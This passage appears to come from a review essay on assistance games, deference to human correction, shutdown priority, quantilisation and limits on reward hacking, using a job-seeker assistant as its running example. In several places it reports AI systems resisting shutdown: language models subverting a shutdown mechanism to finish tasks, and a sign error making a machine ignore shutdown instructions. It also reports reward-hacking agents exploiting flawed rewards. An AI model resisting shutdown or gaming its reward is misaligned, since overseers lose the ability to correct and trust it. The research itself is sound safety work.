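Asking is worth more than accepting if the job-seeker is right more than 70% of the time, which is also how confident the assistant is that the job is good. The two percentages match only because the possible gain and loss are equal. If the assistant were 95% sure that the job was worth 10 but thought it might otherwise be worth −100, accepting would be worth 4.5, and asking a job-seeker who is right 90% of the time would be worth 8.05.

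*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) proves the general result for a robot that can act at once, switch itself off, or propose an action and let a person decide. If the person always chooses correctly, proposing is never worse than the alternatives, and it is strictly better when the robot thinks the action might turn out either good or bad.

For people who make mistakes, they assume that the robot's estimate of the action's value follows a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ². Then

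gain from deferring = σ² × *s* − |μ| × *c*

Here *s* is how quickly the person's chance of approving rises as the action gets better, and *c* is the chance that they overrule the robot's best guess. If lightning switched the robot off at random, *s* would be zero, so the robot could gain nothing from allowing it. A person's decision, by contrast, carries information about what they want. If the person is a toddler travelling alone in a self-driving car, *s* is small, and the car shouldn't give them an off switch.

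Designers can't fix this by making the robot as uncertain as possible. A robot that is more uncertain than the evidence warrants defers more but achieves less, and the loss grows with the number of actions it can choose from.

### Why uncertainty is necessary but not sufficient

Benavoli and colleagues connect this result to preference learning. In their version, the person first sends the machine comparisons between options. The machine uses them to calculate a probability distribution over possible utility functions, then decides whether to adopt a new option, keep the existing one, or defer to the person. The result first appeared in *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025).

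To apply their formula to a simple case, suppose the machine's best estimate is that the new option is worth 1 more than the existing one, so acting at once has an expected value of 1. A perfect chooser always picks the better option, while an error-prone chooser misjudges each option's value by a random amount with a standard deviation of 1.

| Standard deviation of the machine's estimate | Value of acting | Value of deferring to a perfect chooser | Value of deferring to an error-prone chooser |
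|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.76 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 1.004 | 0.80 |
| 2 | 1 | 1.40 | 1.26 |

Deferring to a person who never makes mistakes is never worse than acting. If the person does make mistakes, a machine that is certain never defers, because by its own estimate the person can only add errors. Uncertainty is therefore necessary for deferring to such a person, but it isn't sufficient, since the machine in the second row has a little uncertainty and still does better by acting. In this example, deferring is better only if the standard deviation is above about 1.3.

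A reward model that gives each option a single score acts as if that score were exactly right, even if it learned it from a few inconsistent answers. Benavoli and colleagues therefore argue against estimating people's utilities with models that make only point predictions. They simulated 1,000 people who each supplied 30 noisy comparisons. The method that kept only a best estimate never deferred, while the three that also represented uncertainty did. Those three made similar decisions, even though some were much cruder than others.

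The machine defers less when asking is inconvenient. A perfect chooser in the second row adds only 0.004, so almost any inconvenience would outweigh the benefit, and a machine that is certain won't defer even to a perfect chooser. Benavoli and colleagues also describe a machine that proposes whatever the person is most likely to approve. It would send the person many requests, which would benefit a company that charges for each use.

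### AssistanceZero

For years, researchers could solve assistance games only when there were few possible goals. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) greatly reduced the computation by using the fact that the person already knows the goal, but studies from those years still typically involved about ten goals or fewer.

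*AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) introduces a game with more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals. An assistant helps a person build a house in a version of the video game Minecraft, on a grid of 11 × 10 × 10 spaces, but only the person knows what the house should look like. The pair gains one point for each correct change to a block and loses one for each incorrect change.

A standard reinforcement learning algorithm, PPO, failed at this. Early in training, most of the assistant's guesses were wrong, so it learned to build almost nothing. AssistanceZero separates inferring the goal from choosing actions. A neural network predicts which block belongs in each space and what the person will do next. The assistant uses these predictions to simulate the results of possible actions before choosing one, much as a chess program does.

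Laidlaw and colleagues compared eight simulated people for training the assistant and chose one that combined planning with imitation of recordings of five real people. They then tested AssistanceZero against two assistants modelled on common ways of training AI systems. One learned to predict what a builder would do next, like software that completes a programmer's code. The other was the same model with further training to imitate an expert helper.

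| Assistant | House completed | Building actions by the simulated person | Share of house built by the assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.0% | 245 | – |
| Predicts the builder | 89.8% | 240 | 2.3% |
| Imitates an expert helper | 90.4% | 241 | 2.9% |
| AssistanceZero | 92.6% | 179 | 26.0% |

In a study with human participants, each person built the same house five times. After a practice round, they built it alone, with the imitating assistant, with AssistanceZero and with a human expert, in random order. They rated AssistanceZero 3.1 out of 5 for helpfulness, compared with 1.7 for the imitating assistant and 4.0 for the expert. They also needed significantly fewer building actions with AssistanceZero than alone. Participants were impressed by how AssistanceZero learned from corrections. When it had built the walls too high and a participant removed a block, it removed the others at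 that height.

The study shows that a machine can infer a complicated goal while helping with it. It doesn't show that this method is better than RLHF, which Laidlaw and colleagues didn't test because they thought it would be hard to apply to the game. The task is also unusually well defined, since every block is either right or wrong and the training program can check which. The researchers suggest that a version for chatbots could use one language model to play the user and another to judge whether the task was done. The judge's score would then be another proxy, and it too would leave out some of what the user wants.

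*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) adapts assistance games to language-model assistants that decide when to ask for clarification. A language model also simulates the user in its tests, but the assistant's internal model of the user differs from that simulated user, which makes the test more realistic than giving the assistant a perfect model.

### Two theoretical advances in 2026

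Two papers from July 2026 show that some assistance games are easier to solve than they look. In the game with an app and a row of buttons, Ananthakrishnan and colleagues guarantee about 63% of what the best fixed rules would earn. The difficulty is the number of possible rules. With ten possible preferences, ten buttons and ten responses, the person has 10¹⁰ possible rules for choosing a button and the assistant has 10¹⁰ for choosing a response, which makes 10²⁰ pairs.

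They avoid searching all of these pairs by optimising only the assistant's rule, which determines the best button for each preference. Each extra pairing of a button with a response also adds less value as pairings accumulate, and efficient methods exist for problems with diminishing returns. For the two to learn together, the person should change their rule rarely and the assistant should adapt quickly. The assistant must also see the reward after every round, which a job assistant could not do.

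In *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026) study how a robot should interpret a helpful hint. A person and a robot have stacked two blocks and will each add one more. The person may want both new blocks at the side, or one at the side and one on top. Suppose the robot initially assigns a 20% probability to the first goal. The person does want that goal and places a block at the side.

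A literal robot assumes that the person acts as if working alone. A person with the first goal would certainly place a block at the side, while a person with the second might start with either position. When the person places a block at the side, the robot's belief in the first goal therefore rises only to 0.2 / (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5), or a third, and it wrongly puts its own block on top. The person has no way to correct the robot, because placing the block on top instead would have made it certain of the second goal.

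A *pragmatic* robot assumes the person is trying to be understood. Someone with the second goal would have chosen the top, because that would have removed all doubt. The robot therefore takes a block at the side as a signal of the first goal and adds another beside it. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac prove that this reasoning gives an optimal solution whenever the person can signal every possible goal without losing any reward. The calculation takes about as long as planning with a known goal. They demonstrate the method only on the block example.

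### When the assumptions are wrong

All these methods can fail if the true objective isn't among the possibilities the machine considers. Suppose a job assistant assumes that people care only about pay and commuting time. A job-seeker tells it to reject a well-paid job nearby because the firm cheats its customers. No weights on pay and commuting time would make this a good instruction, so the assistant can only explain it as a mistake. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (2017) proves that a robot of the kind it studies will disobey even a person's first order if none of its hypotheses makes that order optimal. Apparent mistakes like this could also lead the assistant to conclude that the job-seeker is unreliable, giving it less reason to defer next time.

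More data can make the machine more confident without making it right. In one of Mindermann and colleagues' simulations, the true reward depended on combinations of features, but the machine considered only rewards in which each feature counted separately. It became nearly certain of its answer and still made poor choices in new situations. Allowing for combinations fixed the problem, so a wider range of hypotheses helps when it includes something close to the truth.

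A wrong model of how people behave has a similar effect. Suppose the assistant initially thinks the job-seeker is equally likely to prefer Boston or Chicago, and they choose Boston in two comparisons. If such choices match their true preference 60% of the time, the probability that they prefer Boston is 69%. An assistant that wrongly assumes the choices match 95% of the time will put it at 99.7%.

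As a safeguard, a machine can check how well its model predicts what people do, and stop if it predicts badly. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017) acknowledges that this would prevent some bad plans, but the check can fail because a programming error may affect another part of the system. In the paper's main example, a reversed sign in the reward leads a machine to ignore instructions to shut down.

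Some researchers worry that pragmatic robots are especially sensitive to such errors, because these robots treat people's actions as deliberate signals. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac reply that a pragmatic robot responds more strongly to what people do, which gives people more control even if the model is inaccurate. That is true for people who know how the robot will interpret them, but someone who wants one block at the side and one on top might start at the side without meaning anything by it. The pragmatic robot would then build the wrong shape, whereas the literal robot, with its 20% starting belief, would build the right one.

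### When the machine stops being uncertain

Another objection is that the machine defers only while it has something to learn. If the assistant became 99% sure that the job was good, accepting would be worth 9.8. Asking someone who is always right would be worth 9.9, but asking someone who is right 90% of the time would be worth only 8.9. This objection is known as the *problem of fully updated deference*, after an Arbital page cited in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024).

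Even a machine that really knows what someone wants may still need to check with them when they have information about the situation that it lacks, as Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note in their paper on the off switch. But they also acknowledge that a machine with another source of information might disable its switch, consult that source and then decide for itself.

I find the reply convincing only if the machine's confidence is justified. A machine with the wrong hypotheses can become certain just as a well-informed one does, so its incentive to defer may disappear when people most need to intervene. *The Specification Trap* (2025) makes the related criticism that the system still optimises against a fixed model of human preferences, even when that model includes uncertainty.

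Benavoli and colleagues instead suggest ranking obedience to a shutdown instruction above any amount of success at the task. The machine would then have to shut down even if it were certain that the person was wrong. This makes this one instruction a command rather than evidence about what else the person wants, and designers would have to decide who may give it.

### When the person does not know either

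Assistance games also assume that the person knows the objective, but not that the person can write it down. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume that the person can't, and require only that the person's choices roughly follow the objective.

Many job-seekers don't meet even this weaker condition. They may still be discovering what they like, or may be unable to rank two offers. *The Specification Trap* argues that if values are incommensurable, the utility function the machine is meant to estimate doesn't exist.

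Letting people decline to choose can keep the machine from inferring a ranking they don't have, but it doesn't restore the argument for deferring to them. In the calculation about the expiring offer, asking was valuable because the job-seeker could tell whether the job was worth 10 or −10. If the job is neither better nor worse for them than letting the offer lapse, their answer can't reveal which option is better. The assistant may still have a good reason to let them choose, since it is their life, but that reason doesn't depend on their knowing something the assistant doesn't.

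## How should a system decide when its estimate is uncertain or incomplete?

An assistant that treats a stated goal as evidence usually ends up with several candidate objectives, and it still has to recommend a job. Suppose it thinks there is a 70% chance that the job-seeker cares mostly about pay and a 30% chance that they care mostly about free time. It has found three offers:

| Offer | Score if pay matters most (70%) | Score if free time matters most (30%) | Expected score |
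|---|---|---|---|
| A: very well paid, very long hours | 10 | −4 | 5.8 |
| B: fairly well paid, normal hours | 5 | 3 | 4.4 |
| C: like B, with slightly lower pay and longer hours | 4 | 2 | 3.4 |

An assistant that maximises expected value recommends A. One that maximises the worst-case score recommends B, which scores at least 3 whichever objective is right. A more modest rule is to reject an offer only if another offer is better under every candidate objective. B is better than C under both objectives, so this rule removes C and leaves A and B.

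The assistant could also ask first. If asking reduces the score by 1 point and the job-seeker always answers correctly, the assistant will choose A 70% of the time and B 30%, for an expected score of 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 3 − 1 = 6.9. That is better than choosing any offer without asking. If the job-seeker sometimes answers wrongly, asking is better only if they are right more than about 80% of the time.

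Eckersley suggests that a system take the option most likely to be best if its probability exceeds the runner-up's by a set margin, and otherwise ask for supervision. A is 70% likely to be best and B 30%, so A leads by 40 points. A system that requires a lead of 30 points would choose A, and one that requires 50 would ask. But this rule ignores the stakes. The decision would be the same even if A scored −4,000 for someone who wanted free time.

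### Comparing scores on different scales

Now multiply every free-time score by 5. The scores still represent the same preferences, but A's expected score falls to 1 and B's rises to 8, so the assistant that maximises expected value now recommends B. Any multiplier above about 1.67 has this effect. Adding the same amount to every free-time score can change the worst-case choice instead:

| Rule | Free-time scores × 5 | Free-time scores + 20 |
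|---|---|---|
| Highest expected value | Changes from A to B | Still A |
| Best worst case | Still B | Changes from B to A |
| Reject only what another offer beats on every objective | Still rejects only C | Still rejects only C |

This is the same difficulty as comparing two people's utilities. One remedy is to rescale each objective so that the worst available offer scores 0 and the best scores 1, but then adding an offer that nobody would take can change the recommendation. With the original offers, A wins by 0.70 to 0.42. If a terrible offer arrives that scores −50 for pay and 0 for free time, A and B both score high on pay after rescaling, and B wins by 0.94 to 0.70.

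Eckersley finds a similar problem in attempts to combine ethical theories. An exchange rate between total and average well-being might seem sensible for today's population, but if the population grew enormously, the total could far outweigh the average. Letting the theories vote in an imaginary parliament doesn't avoid the problem either.

Expected value is a good rule when the candidate estimates share a scale. Suppose the assistant doesn't know whether an hour less commuting each day is worth $2,000 or $8,000 a year to the job-seeker. Both estimates are in dollars of the same person's salary, so averaging them makes sense. The worst-case rule is easier to defend when the probabilities are little more than guesses and one outcome could be disastrous, but it also needs a common scale and a sensible zero point.

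The rejection rule is appropriate when the stakeholder's preferences really are incomplete. If the job-seeker values both pay and free time but has no exchange rate between them, neither objective is the right one, and the 70% is not the probability of anything. Asking which one they really care about would not uncover a fact worth 6.9 points. The assistant should drop C, explain how A and B differ, and let the job-seeker choose. It could also search further for a clearly better option, one of the responses Eckersley lists. For example, the employer offering A might agree to shorter hours.

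This rule often leaves a lot undecided, and each extra objective tends to leave more. It is also vulnerable to errors in the learned objectives. For example, in the model by Drago and colleagues, people's answers don't show how far apart an option's scores are. Suppose the assistant gets the sum of each offer's scores right but underestimates the gap between them by half. It will record B's scores of 5 and 3 as 4.5 and 3.5, and another offer's scores of 5.5 and 0 as about 4.1 and 1.4. It will then reject the other offer, even though that offer's true score for pay is higher than B's.

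Drago and colleagues prove that a system that optimises the sum of the learned scores still finds the right options. With two objectives, a system that tries different weights will find only options that are best under some weighting of the true objectives, but it may miss options that strongly favour one objective. With three or more objectives, the guarantee weakens as the weights become less equal.

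### Requirements that always come first

A job-seeker might let the assistant trade pay against hours but never let it resign on their behalf without asking. A requirement has *lexical priority* if the system compares options on that requirement first and uses everything else only to break ties, as a dictionary sorts words by their first letter before their second. Role-based rules often have lexical priority.

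Benavoli and colleagues explain why a large bonus for obeying a shutdown instruction doesn't guarantee that a system will obey. Suppose the system gets 100 points for obeying and 30 for each task it completes. It will obey if disobeying would let it complete three more tasks, but not if it could complete four. An infinite bonus doesn't work either, because infinity plus 5 is no larger than infinity plus 3, so a system that obeys would get the same score for good work as for bad.

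Designers should also build the priority in rather than rely on the system to learn it. If the training comparisons don't record whether the person had asked for a shutdown, the system learns to prefer whichever outcome was more common. It might then try to shut itself down unasked or avoid shutting down when asked. Benavoli and colleagues cite tests in which several language models, including GPT-5, Grok 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, sometimes subverted a shutdown mechanism to finish a task. Most models resisted more when the instruction to allow shutdown was in the system prompt, which is supposed to outrank the user's messages.

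The drawback of lexical priority is that lower-ranked goals count only when higher-ranked ones tie. If free time came first, the assistant would choose B, which scores 3 for free time, over an offer that scored 2.99 for free time and 1,000 for pay. Uncertainty makes this worse. Benavoli and colleagues point out that a robot that put "do not kill" first might refuse to drive out for a coffee, because every car journey carries some risk of killing someone. Designers could tell it to treat tiny risks as zero, but over a million journeys those risks might add up to a large one.

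Lexical priority works best for clear yes-or-no requirements whose consequences people can prepare for. Shutdown is a good candidate. If an aircraft's autopilot switches off, a qualified pilot can take over.

### Choosing from the top instead of the very top

Designers can also limit how hard a system pursues its estimate. The best-known proposal is *quantilisation*, from Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit research group. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) explains that the system starts with a distribution of actions that people trust, such as those a person would probably take. It ranks them by expected utility and picks at random from, say, the top 10%.

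The earlier example of job adverts, in which the top-scoring 2% were glowing adverts for poor jobs, shows the effect. If the assistant picks at random from the top of the ranking, the results are:

| Adverts it picks from | Average score | Average true quality |
|---|---|---|
| All of them | 0.55 | 0.74 |
| Top 50% | 0.62 | 0.88 |
| Top 10% | 0.62 | 0.80 |
| Top 5% | 0.63 | 0.70 |
| Top 2% | 0.64 | 0.40 |

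Glowing adverts for poor jobs make up 2% of all adverts but 20% of the top 10%. This tenfold increase is the largest possible, because choosing at random from the top 10% makes any action at most ten times as likely. Taylor's guarantee follows from this limit, so the expected harm is at most ten times that of following the trusted distribution.

A quantiliser that chooses from the top 10% of actions could cause up to ten times the expected harm of ordinary behaviour, which may still be far too much. If one ordinary action in 1,000 is disastrous, the risk could rise to 1% per decision. Over 100 decisions, the chance of at least one disaster would then rise from about 10% to 63%. Taylor also found that quantilisers perform poorly in repeated games.

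*Embedded Agency* (2019) raises further objections. Someone has to supply the trusted distribution and choose the percentage, and there is no obvious way to do either. Lowering the percentage can seem to improve performance until the system suddenly fails, just as the average score in the table keeps rising while quality collapses. A quantiliser also has no special reason to ensure that any system it builds is a quantiliser too. MIRI replies that a quantiliser will rarely hand its decisions to a maximiser if the trusted distribution makes doing so very unlikely, but this makes choosing the right distribution even more important.

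*How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) tested quantilisation on three simple games, using networks that imitated the highest-scoring human demonstrations. Agents that maximised the flawed reward exploited it every time. In pinball, for example, the agent trapped the ball between two bumpers, where it could bounce indefinitely. The quantilisers did better than these agents in all three games, but only one quantiliser, in a game with a hopping robot, clearly beat plain imitation of all the demonstrations. In the other two games, the quantilisers did somewhat worse than imitation.

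The theoretical guarantee applied in only one of the three games, Pinball. It requires a limit on how much the reward can underestimate an action. Without this limit, the demonstrations might be good on average only because a few actions had large hidden benefits, and a quantiliser could discard those actions.

### Tests on language models

When developers pick the highest-scoring of several answers from a language model, they can limit optimisation by generating fewer answers. Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025) prove in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* that, under fairly common assumptions, the average true quality of the chosen answer changes direction at most once as the number of answers grows. If quality rises and then starts to fall, it has passed its peak. But if quality falls from the start, it may rise later, so a developer who stops at the first decline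 could miss an improvement.

They also study a softer rule that picks each answer with a probability proportional to exp(λ × score), where a smaller λ makes the choice more random. With 100 job adverts and λ set to 20, this would give an average quality of about 0.86, compared with 0.47 for always taking the highest score. In their experiments, tuning such rules reduced reward hacking and added very little computation. However, tuning them requires examples with both a proxy score and a true score, and developers usually lack true scores.

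*Evaluation of Best-of-N Sampling Strategies for Language Model Alignment* (Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues, 2025) analyses rules that add a regularisation term to the score, and proposes a randomised version with a worst-case guarantee. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) penalises atypical answers, and tests this on mathematics and reasoning problems.

None of these methods works if the score contains no useful information. If the scores of job adverts were unrelated to quality, choosing from the top 50% would be no better than choosing from all of them. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* recommends improving the score as well as limiting optimisation, because a reshaped score can still fail under aggressive optimisation.

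### Using several proxies

Another approach is to average several reward models or AI judges, so that an answer can't win by exploiting the mistakes of just one. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, show how much this helps. If each of *J* judges has errors with variance σ², and the average correlation between their errors is ρ, the variance of the average error is

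σ² × (1/*J* + ρ(*J* − 1)/*J*)

If five judges each have error variance σ² and their errors are independent, their average has error variance 0.2σ². If the correlation between their errors is 0.5, the variance is 0.6σ², and even 100 judges reduce it only to about 0.505σ². The average of any number of judges with this correlation is less accurate than the average of two independent judges, which has error variance 0.5σ².

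Disagreement between the judges doesn't reveal the errors they share. Suppose five judges all give long answers two points too many. Their scores would be the same if the judges were accurate and long answers really deserved those two points. Afrin and Shihab prove that developers can't distinguish these cases using the judges' scores alone, so developers need an outside measure of quality.

A single outside measure has errors that look the same as an error all the judges share. Afrin and Shihab suggest using two outside measures that work differently, such as a program that checks answers and a separate AI judge. If the two measures' errors are independent, comparing the measures separates their errors from the judges' own. Their tests on several families of language models supported the theory, but also showed that disagreement is a limited warning sign when systems search harder for high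 scores.

The judges may also use different scales. If one marks from 0 to 100 and another from 0 to 10, the average mostly reflects the first. Ranks don't solve this, because they omit the size of the gap between first and second place, which may be much larger for one judge than for another. Neth adds that even a large set of proxies can omit something important if nobody knows how to measure it.

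### Revising the proxy

Designers could also keep changing the proxy. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell propose choosing its features by *sensitivity*, which is how much true utility rises when a feature gets slightly more of the available resources.

In the recommender example, revenue and engagement start at 3, and diversity and well-being start at 6. Because the sum of the features' squares is limited, a feature's sensitivity is 1 divided by twice its value, or 1/6 for revenue and engagement and 1/12 for the other two. The proxy should therefore begin with revenue and engagement. Once all four features reach 5, their sensitivities are equal and true utility is at its maximum of 20. The designer should stop the system there, because further trades would lower true utility.

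Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that revising the proxy in this way keeps increasing true utility if the system wastes nothing and changes the world slowly enough for people to respond. A wasteful system might destroy a huge amount of well-being for a tiny gain in revenue, and the only safe instruction would be to switch it off immediately.

Designers might instead require the system to leave every omitted feature unchanged. With diversity and well-being fixed at 6, revenue and engagement could each rise to about 3.7, which would increase true utility from 18 to about 19.5. Combining the two methods would reach the maximum. At each step, designers would let the system trade only the most sensitive feature against the least sensitive one and hold everything else constant.

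Neth objects that these methods require the same information that people lacked when they chose to use a proxy. To calculate sensitivities, the designer has to measure every feature and its effect on true utility. Holding features constant is also hard if nobody can measure them. The proof that the combined method reaches the maximum also relies on compactness, which Neth considers too strong a condition.

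Neth finds a less demanding strategy more plausible, and calls it "chill optimization". The strategy is to build the best proxy available, optimise it until things start getting worse, then stop and try to build a better one. It requires knowing only whether true utility is rising or falling. It might not improve on the starting point, since things could get worse immediately, but it limits the damage.

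Even the direction of change can be hard to detect. A recommender's effects on a community might take years to appear, and a recession could make people unhappy even while the recommender was helping them. An institution may have legal reasons to keep pursuing a failing measure, and an AI system might resist being switched off. Neth concludes that proxy failure is a robust problem, although stopping early seems reasonable for public policy and perhaps for AI.

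### What to hand on with a representation

Most of these methods need information that a score does not contain, such as what the formula omits or whether the job-seeker has an exchange rate between pay and free time. The following list is a synthesis, not a standard that any of these researchers propose. Each item would help prevent a failure described earlier.

| What to hand on | Failure it addresses | Example for the job-seeker |
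|---|---|---|
| Source and scope | A reward that explained why someone took a course gave bad advice after the course lost its accreditation | Based on 40 choices between adverts for office jobs in Boston |
| Known omissions | Maximising a proxy drove the features it left out to their minimum | Friendships, worthwhile work and holidays |
| Uncertainty | A machine that kept only its best estimate never deferred to people who make mistakes | An hour less commuting each day is worth $2,000 to $8,000 a year |
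| Unresolved conflicts | Averaging two utility functions created a preference that the person didn't have | No exchange rate between pay and free time |
| Expiry date | A recommender with outdated preferences kept showing video clips to someone who had gone back to books | Check again in June, or sooner if family circumstances change |
| Who can correct it | An assistant that considered only pay and commuting treated an objection to a dishonest firm as a mistake | The job-seeker, at any time and in their own words |

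Uncertainty and unresolved conflicts need separate entries because they call for different responses. The assistant could ask more questions to narrow the range for commuting, and could use an average in the meantime. It should not use an average to hide the conflict between pay and free time, and more questions may not resolve that conflict.

The entries are useful only if the downstream system acts on them. An assistant that negotiates contracts should check the omissions, find holidays listed there, and ask before giving any up. If it receives an offer for outdoor work in Chicago, it should recognise that the score was not based on jobs like that.

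People can't list omissions they haven't thought of, so whoever builds the representation should also arrange a check that doesn't depend on the score. Wahi recommends that developers preserve such independent evidence when they optimise language models. For the job-seeker, the check could simply be to ask, three months into a new job, whether they would take it again. If highly rated jobs keep disappointing them, something is wrong with the score, even if nobody yet knows what it left out.
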